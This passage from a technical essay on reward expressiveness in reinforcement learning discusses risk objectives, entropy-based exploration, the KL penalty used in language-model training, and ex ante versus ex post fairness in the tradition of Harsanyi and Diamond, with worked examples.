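One real exception to the match with expected utilities is an objective that equals 1 if the return is certain not to be negative, and 0 otherwise. No reward recovers this ranking, because a policy with a 1% chance of a negative return ties with one that has a 90% chance. But the objective is indifferent to mixtures, so the method can optimise it when runs have limited length and there is no discounting. This is possible because optimising requires only a best policy, not the full ranking. Maximising a reward of 1 for every non-negative return would also find one.

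Pires and colleagues tested the approach with a neural network that receives the stock as an extra input. In a four-by-four grid with rewards of 2 in one corner and −1 in another, they gave a single trained agent eight different target returns between −8 and 7. Over 30 training runs, the average error for each target was at most 0.15. In another grid, where the only reward was 2 and γ was ½, the agent obtained returns of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and less by waiting the right number of steps before collecting the reward.

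The CVaR experiment offered the agent a safe exit worth 1 and a more valuable exit next to cells that gave a penalty of 2 half the time. The same trained agent chose the safe exit when τ was small and the risky one more often as τ grew. Sometimes it earned nothing, which is poor at any level of risk aversion. This happened because errors in its estimated returns made it choose a bad initial stock, after which every action looked equally good and it moved at random.

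## Entropy of outcomes and of visited states

An owner may want a robot's deliveries to be hard to predict, or want an agent to explore its surroundings evenly. The usual measure for both is entropy. For a distribution P over outcomes x, it is

H(P) = −Σ P(x) log P(x).

The entropy is 0 if one outcome is certain and log n if n outcomes are equally likely. With natural logarithms, a fair coin has an entropy of log 2, or about 0.69.

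### The entropy of the outcome

As the parcel example showed, no reward on histories can rank policies by the entropy of the outcome. "Always Ann" and "always Bob" both have entropy 0, so the reward would have to tie them. A linear objective that ties them must also tie their even mixture, but that mixture is a fair coin toss, which has entropy log 2.

The argument also holds when the two outcomes are uncertain. Entropy is strictly concave, so a mixture of two different distributions always has more entropy than the weighted average of their entropies. If the two distributions have equal entropy, their mixture has more than either, and no reward can reproduce that ordering. With three possible recipients, the chances (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.2, 0.7) both have an entropy of about 0.80, while their even mixture (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) has about 1.05.

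An exception arises when the agent has so little control that no two of its distributions have equal entropy. Suppose a faulty sorting machine diverts half of Ann's parcels to Bob, so that her chance of getting the parcel is at most ½. Entropy then rises with her chance, and a reward of 1 whenever she gets the parcel ranks every policy correctly. But if someone repairs the machine, the same reward makes the robot deliver to Ann every time, and the entropy falls to 0.

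### Visits within a run and across runs

In *maximum state entropy exploration*, an agent receives no reward and tries to spread its visits evenly over the states. Mutti, De Santi and Restelli (2022) argue in *The Importance of Non-Markovianity in Maximum State Entropy Exploration* that the resulting policy is a good starting point for learning later tasks in the same environment, and that visiting states evenly helps an agent find rare rewards.

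"Evenly" can mean within each run or on average over many runs. Suppose there are two rooms and two time steps, and the agent now chooses which room to be in at each step. The table gives three entropies for each of four policies.

| Policy | Entropy of the trajectory | Entropy of the average visits | Average entropy of visits per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pick a room at random and stay | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
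| Visit each once, left first | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Toss a coin at each step | 1.39 | 0.69 | 0.35 |

An agent that picks one of two rooms at random and stays there has an expected occupancy of (½, ½), with an entropy of log 2. An agent that visits each room once has the same expected occupancy. But the entropy of occupancy within a single run is 0 for the first agent and log 2 for the second, which splits its time evenly between the rooms in every run.

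Only the last column is linear in the trajectory distribution. It assigns a fixed score of log 2 to left–right and right–left, and 0 to the other two trajectories, so a reward of log 2 for changing rooms can express it. In longer runs, the state would need to include a count of the visits to each room. The middle column is not linear, for the same reason as outcome entropy. "Always left" and "always right" each score 0, but their even mixture, "pick a room at random and stay", scores log 2.

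The difference between the last two columns shows how much the runs differ from one another. It equals the average *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* of a run's visits from the overall average, where

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x)/Q(x)].

The KL divergence is 0 if P and Q are the same and positive otherwise. When an agent picks one of two rooms and stays there, the fractions of time it spends in each room are (1, 0) or (0, 1) in any given run. The divergence of either from (½, ½) is log 2, which accounts for the whole difference.

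Adding memory does not make the entropy of average visits linear. *Active Inference as a Convex Markov Decision Process* (2026) shows this for a related objective, expected free energy, which comes from a theory of how brains choose actions. Including the history in the state produces a larger problem of the same kind, and the objective is still a convex function of average visits. Augmentation can also change what the entropy measures. If the state contains the full history, a run of T steps visits T different augmented states, so the entropy of its visits is log T whatever the agent does. The designer therefore has to keep counting visits to the original states.

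High entropy of average visits does not guarantee that an agent learns much, either. In an example from *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026), an agent does not know which of two worlds it is in. The action RANDOM leads to two states equally often in both worlds, and the action TEST reveals which world it is. RANDOM spreads visits most evenly, so every policy that maximises the entropy never takes TEST. The agent's histories have the same probabilities in both worlds, so it can never tell the worlds apart.

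### Why an agent needs memory to explore in one run

Mutti, De Santi and Restelli argue that exploration research usually optimises the entropy of average visits, although in practice an agent has only a limited number of runs. In their main example, an agent starts between two rooms with just enough time to see everything in both. A person would explore one room and then the other. An agent that tosses a fair coin whenever it is in the middle covers the same room twice in half of its runs, but its average visits are still perfectly even.

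Memory gives the agent no advantage when the objective is the entropy of average visits. For any history-dependent policy, some policy that uses only the current state and the time has the same average visits. In each state at each time, this policy takes each action with the history-dependent policy's average probability over the histories that reach that state at that time.

Memory can increase the average entropy per run. Mutti and colleagues treat each run's entropy as a single reward at the end of the run, so some deterministic history-dependent policy is optimal. They also prove that an agent without memory does strictly worse whenever its best policy has to randomise. Such an agent randomises because the right action in a state depends on how it got there, which it cannot remember, so it sometimes chooses the wrong action.

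The memoryless policies in this theorem may depend on the time, so if nothing in the environment is random, the agent can use a clock instead of memory. For example, it can go left at the start and right when half the time is up. In a noisy environment, the agent can't infer where it has been from the time alone.

The experiments test the theory in two environments with three states each. The first is a simplified version of the two rooms with nine steps, where the memoryless policies used for comparison also cannot use the time step. The best history-dependent policy always produced an ideal run, while the best memoryless one chose at random in the middle and often did not. The second environment, River Swim, has ten steps and a far end that is hard to reach. Both agents reached it equally well, but only the one with memory could then balance its visits to the earlier states. Remembering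 the last two states is enough for a perfect score in the first environment, but in River Swim any memory shorter than the full run lowers the score.

Finding the best history-dependent policy is NP-hard in general. With three states and ten steps, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible state sequences. But the entropy of a run depends only on how often the agent visits each state, and ten visits can produce only 66 different sets of counts. The agent therefore needs to track only the counts and its current state, though the number of possible sets of counts grows quickly with the number of states.

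### From one run to infinitely many

A designer can also score a batch of n runs by the entropy of their pooled visits, then take the expectation over batches. With n = 1, this is the average entropy per run, and as n grows, it approaches the entropy of the average visit distribution. For the agent that picks a room at random and stays, the expected score is 0 for one run, 0.35 for two, 0.64 for ten, and 0.69 in the limit.

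In general, only the single-run version is linear in the trajectory distribution. A score for two runs depends on the probabilities of pairs of trajectories, as variance does. With n = 2, "always left" and "always right" both still score 0, but their even mixture scores 0.35.

Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2022), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning*, study what happens when a designer optimises for infinitely many runs but deploys the agent for only n. They point out that an investor uses a trading strategy in the real world only once, so its performance averaged over imaginary repetitions matters little. With confidence 1−δ, they bound the loss by

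4LT √(2S log(4T/δ) / n),

where S is the number of states, T is the length of a run, and L limits how fast the objective can change with the visit frequencies. The guarantee is weak for small batches. With three states, ten steps, L = 1 and δ = 0.05, it takes about 6.4 million runs to guarantee a loss below 0.1. Entropy does not even have a finite L unless every frequency stays above some positive minimum, because its slope becomes infinite as a frequency approaches 0.

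The loss can be large in simple cases. In the two-room example, optimising the entropy of average visits doesn't favour visiting each room once over picking a room at random and staying there. But staying reduces the entropy of visits within a single run from log 2 to zero.

Mutti and colleagues list imitation of an expert, exploration and risk aversion among the objectives for which the number of runs matters. It doesn't matter for expected return, with or without a limit on another expected total. But the problem with the limit violates independence, so even when the number of runs doesn't matter, there may be no reward that reproduces an objective's ranking.

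They had also suggested that the difference would fade in endless runs. Santos, Sardinha and Melo (2025), in *The Number of Trials Matters in Infinite-Horizon General-Utility Markov Decision Processes*, show that this is not true in general. With discounting, the early steps keep most of the weight, so runs can differ however long they last. For a cost whose curvature is at least c, they prove that the expected cost over K runs exceeds the cost of the average visits by at least

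(c/2K) × the sum of the variances of the visit frequencies.

Negative entropy has c = 1. The same argument applies to "pick a room at random and stay", where each room's frequency has a variance of ¼, so the difference is at least 1/(4K). For K = 10 runs, this lower bound is 0.025, and the actual difference is 0.053. The difference also has a proven upper bound that shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, apart from a small term for cutting off long runs.

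If only long-run averages count, the environment determines whether the number of runs matters. An environment is *unichain* if every deterministic stationary policy eventually settles into a single set of states that it keeps revisiting. Each run of a given stationary policy then has the same long-run visit frequencies, and Santos and colleagues prove that the number of runs makes no difference for continuous, bounded objectives. In other environments, different runs can get stuck in different parts, as when an agent picks a room and never leaves. Santos and colleagues also ran simulations with 100 random seeds in which they added a small chance of moving from any state to any other. With this change, the number of runs no longer mattered for long-run averages in any of their three examples, but it still mattered for discounted visits.

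The unichain result implies that a reward with memory can rank all stationary policies in a unichain environment by the entropy of their average visits. The reward at each step is the change in the entropy of the visits so far. Without discounting, these rewards add up to the entropy of the run's long-run visits, which is the same in almost every run of a stationary policy.

The expected total reward may no longer equal the entropy once the agent can use its history. Suppose one stationary policy spends 90% of its time on the left and another spends 90% on the right. Both have an entropy of about 0.33. An agent that tosses a coin at the start to choose which policy to follow forever spends, on average, half its time on each side. The entropy of its average visits is therefore 0.69, but its expected total reward is still 0.33.

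In a later paper, *Solving General-Utility Markov Decision Processes in the Single-Trial Regime with Online Planning*, Santos, Sardinha and Melo (2025) look for good policies for a single run. They add to the state a running record of discounted visits to each state and action, and the cost, computed at the end, depends only on this record. For most discount factors, the record has as many possible values as there are histories, because a visit at time t adds γᵗ, so the record reflects when each visit happened. The record is easier to update than a growing list of past events, but they prove that deciding whether any policy meets a given cost is still NP-hard, even for smooth convex costs.

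Their method searches a tree of possible futures from the current state instead of computing a policy for every history. It had access to a simulator and ran 4,000 search iterations before each action. Cutting off an endless run after H steps adds an error of at most 8Lγᴴ, which is about 0.0002L for γ = 0.9 and H = 100. The table gives the average penalty for uneven visits over ten runs in a small example and three standard test environments, where lower is better.

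| Policy | Small example | FrozenLake | Taxi | Mountain car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 0.12 | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Best policy for average visits | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Tree search with a record of visits | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.61 |

In FrozenLake, Taxi and mountain car, the policy that is best for average visits improves only slightly on random actions, while the tree search improves considerably more. The search also does better on imitation tasks, except in Taxi, where the two do equally well.

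### Entropy bonuses in training

Designers often reward the entropy of the agent's choices, as opposed to its visits. The two are connected through the entropy of the trajectory. For runs of fixed length, the trajectory entropy is the sum of three parts: the entropy of the starting state, the expected entropy of the environment's transitions, and the expected entropy of the agent's action choices. A reward can express the expected entropy of the transitions, because the environment fixes the entropy of each one. The entropy of the choices is

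E[Σ −log π(aₜ | hₜ)].

A training program can calculate −log π(a | h) after each action and add it to the ordinary reward, but this term depends on the policy being scored. The same trajectory can therefore have different total rewards under different policies. If the parcel robot chooses Ann with probability ½, a delivery to her adds log 2, or 0.69. If it chooses her with probability 0.9, a delivery to her adds 0.11 and a delivery to Bob adds 2.30. The record of the run does not contain these probabilities, so no memory computed from it can supply them.

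Freezing the probabilities would turn the term into a real reward, equal up to a constant to the local utility function of entropy. If Ann is currently the more likely choice, this reward favours always choosing Bob.

Subramani and colleagues examine such objectives in a general form, which they call regularised reinforcement learning:

J(π) = E[Σ γᵗ (R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) − αF[π(sₜ)])].

Here F can be any function of the action probabilities in a state. They prove (Proposition B.35) that this form can express rankings that no function of trajectories can. The proof uses an environment like the parcel problem, with two actions that lead to equal returns. It takes F to be the entropy and α to be positive, so the objective penalises randomness. The two deterministic policies tie and every random policy ranks below them, which is impossible for an average of trajectory scores. If α is negative, the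 objective rewards randomness, so the random policies rank above both, and the same argument applies.

The task of pressing a different button in each room requires memory. A regularised objective with a Markov reward cannot express it, because the extra term also depends on one state at a time. Reward machines can express that task but not the entropy bonus.

A designer may add an entropy bonus only to help training, not because entropy is part of the goal. Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* that entropy and KL penalties often make optimisation more stable and easier to analyse. An entropy bonus also encourages exploration and makes an agent less likely to settle on a poor deterministic policy. A designer who wants only these benefits can reduce the bonus to zero by the end of training, since a bonus that remains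 affects which policy is best.

### The KL penalty for language models

A common way to train a language model is to reward its responses while penalising it for moving too far from a reference model π_ref, usually the same model before this stage of training. For a given prompt, let π(y) be the probability of a complete response y and r(y) its reward. The objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β KL(π‖π_ref),

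where β > 0 sets the strength of the penalty. Writing out the KL divergence separates the objective into two parts:

J(π) = Σ π(y) [r(y) + β log π_ref(y)] + β H(π).

The first part is linear because the reference model is fixed and each response has a fixed score. All of the nonlinearity comes from the entropy of the model's own responses.

The best policy follows from a short calculation. Define

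π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β).

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β log[π*(y)/π_ref(y)] + β log Z. Substituting this into the objective gives

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π*).

The first term does not depend on π, and the KL divergence is 0 only when π = π*, so π* is the unique optimum. If rewards are finite, the exponential is never 0, so π* gives positive probability to every response that the reference model could give. π* is therefore stochastic whenever the reference model has more than one possible response.

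For example, suppose the reference model gives response A (reward 0) with probability 0.8 and response B (reward 1) with probability 0.2. The table shows the objective for β = 1.

| Policy | Expected reward | KL penalty | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0 | 0.22 | −0.22 |
| Always B | 1 | 1.61 | −0.61 |
| Reference model, B with probability 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Optimum, B with probability 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.11 | 0.30 |

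The optimum is a mixture of "always A" and "always B" and scores higher than either, so no reward on histories can reproduce this ranking. A weaker penalty moves the optimum towards B, which has the higher reward. The probability of B rises to 0.65 for β = 0.5 and to 0.9998 for β = 0.1, but never reaches 1.

More memory cannot help here. A language model writes its response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each choice can depend on all the text so far. If that text is the state, the state already contains the whole history. Training programs can split the penalty into a term β log(π/π_ref) for each token, and these terms add up to β log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] for a response y, but each term still depends on the current policy.

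Fixing the charges at their optimal values makes the reward constant, as it does for outcome entropy. In the example, A and B then both give a reward of about 0.295, so every policy is optimal.

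## Fairness of chances and fairness of results

Entropy ranks a fair coin toss between Ann and Bob above every other way of choosing because the toss is the hardest to predict. Many people would prefer it instead because it is fair to both of them. Fairness can mean equal chances or equal shares. The record of a run shows the share each person received, but not the chances they had.

### Harsanyi's theorem

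The economist John Harsanyi applied the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms to a whole society in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). Suppose that each person's preferences between lotteries satisfy the four axioms, and that the same is true of an observer who judges on behalf of everyone. The observer also follows the *Pareto principle*. If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the observer, and if one lottery is better for someone and worse for nobody, the observer prefers it. The observer must then rank lotteries by a weighted sum of people's expected utilities,

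a₁E[u₁] + a₂E[u₂] + … + aₙE[uₙ],

with positive weights. Harsanyi's original version assumed only the part about indifference, which leaves the signs of the weights open.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give a proof for two people that needs little mathematics. Set each person's worst outcome to 0 and best outcome to 1. Let m(x, y) be the observer's utility when Ann has x and Bob has y, with m(0, 0) = 0. Now compare two lotteries, each decided by one fair coin:

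- Heads gives Ann x and Bob y, and tails gives both of them 0.
- Heads gives Ann x and Bob 0, and tails gives Ann 0 and Bob y.

Ann has a one-half chance of x in both lotteries, and Bob has a one-half chance of y. Both are indifferent, so the observer must be too. Since the observer averages utilities, ½m(x, y) = ½m(x, 0) + ½m(0, y), and therefore

m(x, y) = m(x, 0) + m(0, y).

Ann is also indifferent between x for certain and a probability x of her best outcome, so m(x, 0) = x · m(1, 0). The same holds for Bob, so m is a weighted sum of x and y.

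This argument assumes that any outcome for Ann can occur together with any outcome for Bob. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that Harsanyi's proof relied on the same assumption without stating it. Later proofs avoid it, but then the weights may not be unique.

The theorem also requires everyone to use the same probabilities. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, describe a project in which Ann gains 20 and Bob loses 10 in one state of the world, while Bob gains 20 and Ann loses 10 in the other. If each gives a probability of 0.6 to the state that suits them, both expect to gain 8, but only because they disagree about which state is more likely. Mongin showed in 1995 that Harsanyi's conditions generally contradict each other when people differ in both their utilities and probabilities. This difficulty does not arise in a reinforcement learning problem with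 a known environment, because the policy and the environment fix one trajectory distribution for everyone.

A sum of utilities can still favour equal shares. If utility is the square root of well-being, two people with 5 units each have a total utility of 4.47, while one person with 10 and another with 0 have a total of 3.16. But Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that the same curve then describes how cautious each person should be about their own well-being, so on Harsanyi's premises, aversion to inequality between people comes with aversion to risk within one life.

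### Diamond's objection

Suppose a parcel is worth 1 to whoever gets it, and Ann and Bob have equal weights. If Ann gets the parcel with probability q, the sum of expected utilities is q + (1−q) = 1 for every q. Harsanyi's observer is therefore indifferent between a fair toss and giving the parcel to Ann. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the toss is better because it gives Bob a "fair shake".

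Diamond's preference violates independence in the same way as the parcel owner's wish for equal chances, because it ranks the two outright gifts equally but their even mixture above both.

*Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (Machina, 1989) describes a mother with one treat and two children. She doesn't mind which child gets the treat, but she would rather toss a coin than choose. The child who loses asks for another toss, since the mother prefers tossing to handing over the treat. She replies that the child has already had a chance. Her answer depends on remembering the toss, so memory matters to how she should act even though it doesn't make her preference linear.

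Harsanyi replied that Ann and Bob had already taken part in a "great lottery of life", in which either could have been born in the other's position, so another lottery adds nothing. Grant and colleagues answered in 2010 that an observer may reasonably treat chances about who someone is differently from chances about what happens to them. Harsanyi also argued that a social observer should meet ordinary standards of rationality. Amartya Sen pointed out that this argument assumes independence is one of those standards.

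Sen raised a difficulty for Diamond too. Adding 100 to Bob's utility in every outcome doesn't change how the sums compare. But if the extra 100 means that Bob is much better off than Ann whoever gets the parcel, tossing a fair coin is no longer obviously fairer than giving it to Ann. Diamond's objection therefore depends on comparing how well off people are, while Harsanyi's sum requires comparing only their gains and losses.

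### Before and after the coin lands

Let W be a function that scores how good a pair of utilities is, taking account of how evenly they are shared. The designer can apply it to people's expected utilities or to their actual ones:

- Ex ante fairness: W(E[u₁], E[u₂])
- Ex post fairness: E[W(u₁, u₂)]

The two formulas always agree if W is a weighted sum, but they can differ a great deal if W is the minimum, so that only the worse-off person counts. Suppose the robot has two parcels and each person's utility is the number of parcels they receive.

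| Policy | Expected parcels for Ann and Bob | Ex ante score | Ex post score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann gets both | 2 and 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One coin, winner takes both | 1 and 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A separate coin for each parcel | 1 and 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| One each | 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 |

When the winner takes both, each person gets one parcel on average, so the ex ante score is 1. But one person always gets nothing, so the ex post score is 0. For any concave W, such as the minimum, the ex ante score is at least as high as the ex post score.

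A reward with memory can express the ex post score because W(u₁, u₂) has a fixed value on each trajectory. Here the state only needs to include who got the first parcel, and the robot earns 1 if the second goes to the other person. The task has the same structure as pressing a different button in each room, with people in place of colours.

No reward can reproduce the ex ante column, because "one coin, winner takes both" scores 1 but is an even mixture of "Ann gets both" and "Bob gets both", which each score 0. A reward can still lead the robot to a best policy here, since "one each" comes first under both criteria. With a single parcel, only the fair toss is best ex ante, and no reward can make it the only optimal policy.

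The ex post criterion gives no reason to toss a coin for a single parcel. Whatever the robot does, one person ends up with nothing, so every value of q scores 0. Mongin and Pivato show that this indifference doesn't depend on using the minimum. Any observer who treats Ann and Bob alike and judges a lottery only by how good its possible results are will be indifferent between tossing the coin and giving the parcel to one of them outright. Egalitarians therefore disagree with one another about Diamond's example, as well as with Harsanyi.

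Fairness of chances gives up the independence premise of Harsanyi's theorem, and fairness of results gives up the Pareto principle. Suppose one coin decides whether both people get a parcel or neither does, and another decides which of them gets the only parcel. Each person has a one-half chance of a parcel under either coin, so both are indifferent, and the Pareto principle requires ranking the coins equally. The ex ante minimum does this, since it is ½ for both coins. The ex post minimum is ½ for the first coin and 0 for the second, so it violates the Pareto principle, though it satisfies independence.

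An ex post criterion can override what everyone prefers. In an example from Mongin and Pivato, two people face a choice between two gambles. In the first, a fair coin decides who gets 9 and who gets 81. In the second, it decides who gets 25 and who gets 64. Each person expects 45 from the first gamble and 44.5 from the second, so both prefer the first. But with W = √u₁ + √u₂, the first always scores 3 + 9 = 12 and the second always scores 5 + 8 = 13. A reward that expresses this W would make an agent choose the gamble that both people like less.

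The choice also matters for public policy. Mongin and Pivato cite Matthew Adler and Chris Sanchirico's observation about disasters that threaten everyone with a small probability but badly hurt only a few, such as terrorist attacks. An ex post criterion typically justifies spending more to prevent them than an ex ante criterion does, because the few victims will be far worse off than everybody else, although before the disaster nobody's expected utility is much lower than anyone else's.

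### Compromises

Some economists want an objective that values both equal chances and equal results. A simple version adds the two scores with weights λ and 1−λ. With λ = ½, the four policies in the table score 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, so each improvement in fairness raises the score. But adding memory to the state still can't express this ranking, because "winner takes both" scores higher than either of the two outright gifts it mixes.

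Larry Epstein and Uzi Segal proposed a quadratic function of people's expected utilities in 1992. Its simplest version is the product E[u₁] × E[u₂]. For a single parcel, this is q(1−q), which is also the variance of the number of parcels Ann receives. Here, though, the designer wants it to be large. Like variance, it multiplies the probabilities of pairs of trajectories.

Marc Fleurbaey's 2010 proposal scores each outcome by the utility level that, if everyone had it, would be as good as that outcome. It then averages these levels over outcomes, so it is linear in the trajectory distribution and memory can express it. It satisfies the Pareto principle when there is no risk and when everyone shares the same risk. But it ranks the toss for Diamond's single parcel and the outright gift equally.

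Ex post criteria also depend on what counts as a result. Matthias Hild, Richard Jeffrey and Mathias Risse argued that an outcome in one description is a gamble in a more detailed one. Suppose each parcel has an independent one-half chance of containing a lamp worth 1. If the run ends at delivery, "one each" gives both people an expected utility of ½, so the minimum is ½. If the run ends when they open the parcels, both have a lamp only a quarter of the time, so the expected minimum is ¼. An alternative that gives each person 0.4 for certain is therefore worse than "one each" if the run ends at delivery and better if it ends at opening, so a designer who wants fair results has to decide when the run ends.

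### Several rewards in reinforcement learning

In *multi-objective reinforcement learning*, the agent receives several rewards at once, for example one for each person it serves. Researchers in this field use the same two formulas, but they call W(E[G₁], E[G₂]), where Gᵢ is the total of reward i, the *scalarised expected returns* criterion, and E[W(G₁, G₂)] the *expected scalarised returns* criterion. The earlier example from Kim and colleagues, in which the best policy depended on whether the logarithm came before or after averaging, involved the choice between these two criteria.

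*It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre et al., 2026) explains when each is appropriate. A company that processes many videos a day cares about average speed and power consumption, so it should average first. A patient who undergoes a treatment once cares how that treatment turns out, so the score should apply to single runs. A designer can also apply W at every step and add up the scores. This suits harms that happen at once, like injury in a car crash, because many gentle bumps do not add up to one severe collision.

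Scoring every step separately is useless for the two parcels because the robot hands over one parcel at a time, so the minimum is 0 at each step under every policy. A Markov reward can express step-by-step scores, but scoring whole runs generally requires remembering each person's total. Mertens and colleagues cite a construction by Cai and colleagues (2023) that turns the whole-run problem into an ordinary one with a larger state. Averaging before scoring has no such construction in general.

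Mertens and colleagues also cite Subramani and colleagues' finding that averaging first can express every ordering of policies that scoring whole runs can. That result concerns stationary policies and lets the designer invent new rewards. It does not hold for the parcels if the robot can remember the first delivery, because "one coin, winner takes both" and "one each, in random order" then have the same occupancy measure, as did the agents that always repeated or always switched colours. No function of expected totals under Markov rewards can tell the two policies apart, but a reward with memory can.

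Mertens and colleagues mainly argue that one problem may need several criteria at once. They give the example of assigning three employees to three tasks that expose them to a toxin. A high dose in a day is dangerous, but so is a moderate dose every day for a month. Each employee's utility falls steeply at around 25 units a day or 400 a month. On the most toxic task, the least skilled employee absorbs 56 units a day, compared with 17.5 for the most skilled.

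Agents trained on different criteria learned different schedules. Scoring each day led to few task changes. Scoring each month led to a rotation that kept everyone near the monthly limit. Averaging over months before scoring led the agent to protect two employees and give the third much more exposure. Combining all three criteria in one objective made this imbalance even larger.

The experiment used a different learning algorithm for each criterion and only three random seeds, so it does not isolate the effect of the criterion. But the shape of the utility curve plausibly explains why one employee was sacrificed. Someone far above the limit loses little from further exposure, so concentrating the harm on one person can raise total utility. Averaging first therefore makes an objective fair only if W also favours even distributions.

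### Harsanyi's theorem for rewards

As mentioned earlier, Skalse and Abate show that any objective a single Markov reward can express can also be expressed as a weighted sum of the original rewards (their Theorem 1). This result is a version of Harsanyi's theorem, in which each original reward corresponds to a person, the single reward to the observer, and trajectories to outcomes. Harsanyi's theorem does not cover this case directly, because there may be infinitely many trajectories and the agent can produce only some distributions over them.

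The proof relies on expected returns being linear in the occupancy measure. If the objective depends only on the expected totals J₁, …, Jₖ, then two policies with the same totals must rank equally, so they must have the same expected return under the single reward. A linear function that doesn't change when J₁, …, Jₖ are all held fixed must be a weighted sum of them, plus a constant.

Although the theorem is about Markov rewards, it also shows why adding finite memory to the state does not help express ex ante fairness. The theorem still applies to the larger environment that includes the memory. There, if a reward that uses the memory reproduces the ranking, so does a weighted sum of the original rewards, which ignores the memory. So if an objective depends only on the original expected totals and cannot be expressed without memory, no finite amount of memory will make it expressible.

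The max-min objective ranks policies by the smallest of the rewards' expected totals. Skalse and Abate conclude, as a corollary, that no Markov reward can express this objective unless one of the rewards has the smallest expected total under every policy. With one parcel, Ann's expected total is q and Bob's is 1−q. Which is smaller depends on q, so the objective is not expressible. If Bob already had three parcels, Ann would always have the smaller expected total, and a reward for giving her the parcel would rank the policies correctly.

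The corollary needs one more exception, for rewards that rank policies in the same order. Suppose Ann and Bob share a house, and q is the chance that it gets a heater. The heater is worth 1 to Ann and 2 to Bob, who pays 0.5 towards it whether or not it arrives. Their expected utilities are q and 2q − 0.5. Bob's is smaller when q is below ½ and Ann's is smaller when q is above ½, but the minimum always rises with q. A reward for delivering the heater therefore ranks all policies correctly by that minimum.

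Skalse and Abate explain the max-min result by suggesting that the best action may depend on how much of each reward the agent already has. This is right for the ex post minimum but not for the minimum of *expected* totals. An agent that chooses between one unit of either reward at every step can toss a fair coin each time, which needs no memory and makes the two expected totals equal and as large as they can jointly be. The obstacle to expressing this objective with a scalar reward is that the objective ranks this random policy above the deterministic ones it mixes.

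### Learning an ex ante objective

An agent can still learn ex ante objectives if the learning method uses more than one run. *Breaking the Bias Barrier in Concave Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Ganesh and Aggarwal, 2026) studies concave functions of expected totals. These include α-fair objectives, common in communication networks, which sum x^(1−α)/(1−α) over people's expected totals x. At α = 0 this is a plain sum, and a larger α gives more weight to whoever has least.

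The method repeatedly adjusts the policy in a direction that improves the objective. It finds this direction by weighting each person's reward by how much the objective would increase if that person's expected total rose slightly. These weights define a local utility function, as in the earlier discussion of smooth objectives. They depend on averages over runs that the agent has to estimate, which introduces a bias.

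For example, suppose the objective is the sum of the logarithms of expected totals, and Ann gets 1 or 3 with equal probability. Her expected total is 2, so the correct weight is ½. If the agent estimates the weight from single runs, its estimate is 1 or ⅓ with equal probability, which averages ⅔. Larger batches of runs reduce the bias, but Ganesh and Aggarwal show that earlier methods of this kind needed on the order of 1/ε⁴ samples to get within ε of the best policy.

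They reduce this to about 1/ε², which is the best possible rate and the same as for ordinary reinforcement learning. For ε = 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, this means 10,000 samples instead of 100 million. The algorithm usually collects a small batch and occasionally a much larger one. It compares the weights estimated from the whole batch with those estimated from half of it, and scales up the difference to make up for how rarely it draws a batch of that size. On average, these corrections add up to the estimate from a very large batch, but require far fewer samples. If W is smooth enough, the bias shrinks faster and a simpler method achieves the same rate. The α-fair objectives are smooth enough as long as every person's expected total stays above some positive minimum.

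### Recording the lottery

Defenders of independence have a strong reply to Diamond, which is that "Bob goes without after a fair toss" and "Bob goes without because someone chose Ann" are different outcomes. The philosopher John Broome argued in *Weighing Goods* (1991) that Bob suffers an unfairness only in the second case. If outcomes include such unfairness, a fair toss is not a mixture of two outright gifts, and preferring it does not violate independence. H. Orri Stefánsson and Richard Bradley developed the related idea in *How Valuable Are Chances?* (2015) that people can value the chances themselves as well as the goods they lead to.

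For a reinforcement learning agent, this reply amounts to recording the lottery in the augmented state. Suppose the robot can hand over the parcel directly or use a lottery machine. The robot sets the machine to a probability q, and the machine gives the parcel to Ann with that probability and otherwise to Bob. The history now includes q, so the designer can reward the robot with min(q, 1−q) for using the machine, whoever wins, and with 0 for a direct gift.

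| Policy | Ann's overall chance | Smaller of the two overall chances | Expected reward from recorded odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the parcel to Ann | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Set the machine to 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Set the machine to ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Toss a private coin, then give directly | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| Toss a private coin between settings 0.9 and 0.1 | ½ | ½ | 0.1 |

The reward makes ½ the only optimal setting. This is consistent with the earlier result that no reward can single out a random policy, because the robot's policy is now deterministic and the environment supplies the randomness. An owner can therefore get the robot to hold a proper lottery.

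An owner who cares about overall chances cannot express that preference by augmenting the state. The last two policies also give Ann and Bob equal chances, but the reward ranks them below the machine at ½. When the robot tosses a private coin and gives the parcel to Ann, the record is the same as if it had always planned to give it to her.

Saving the robot's random numbers is not enough to fix this. Suppose the robot draws a number between 0 and 1 and gives the parcel to Ann if the number is below some threshold. A run in which the robot draws 0.37 and delivers to Ann looks the same whether the threshold was 0.5 or 0.99. Copying the threshold from the policy into the record would bring back the problem with entropy bonuses, since the same choice would earn different rewards under different policies.

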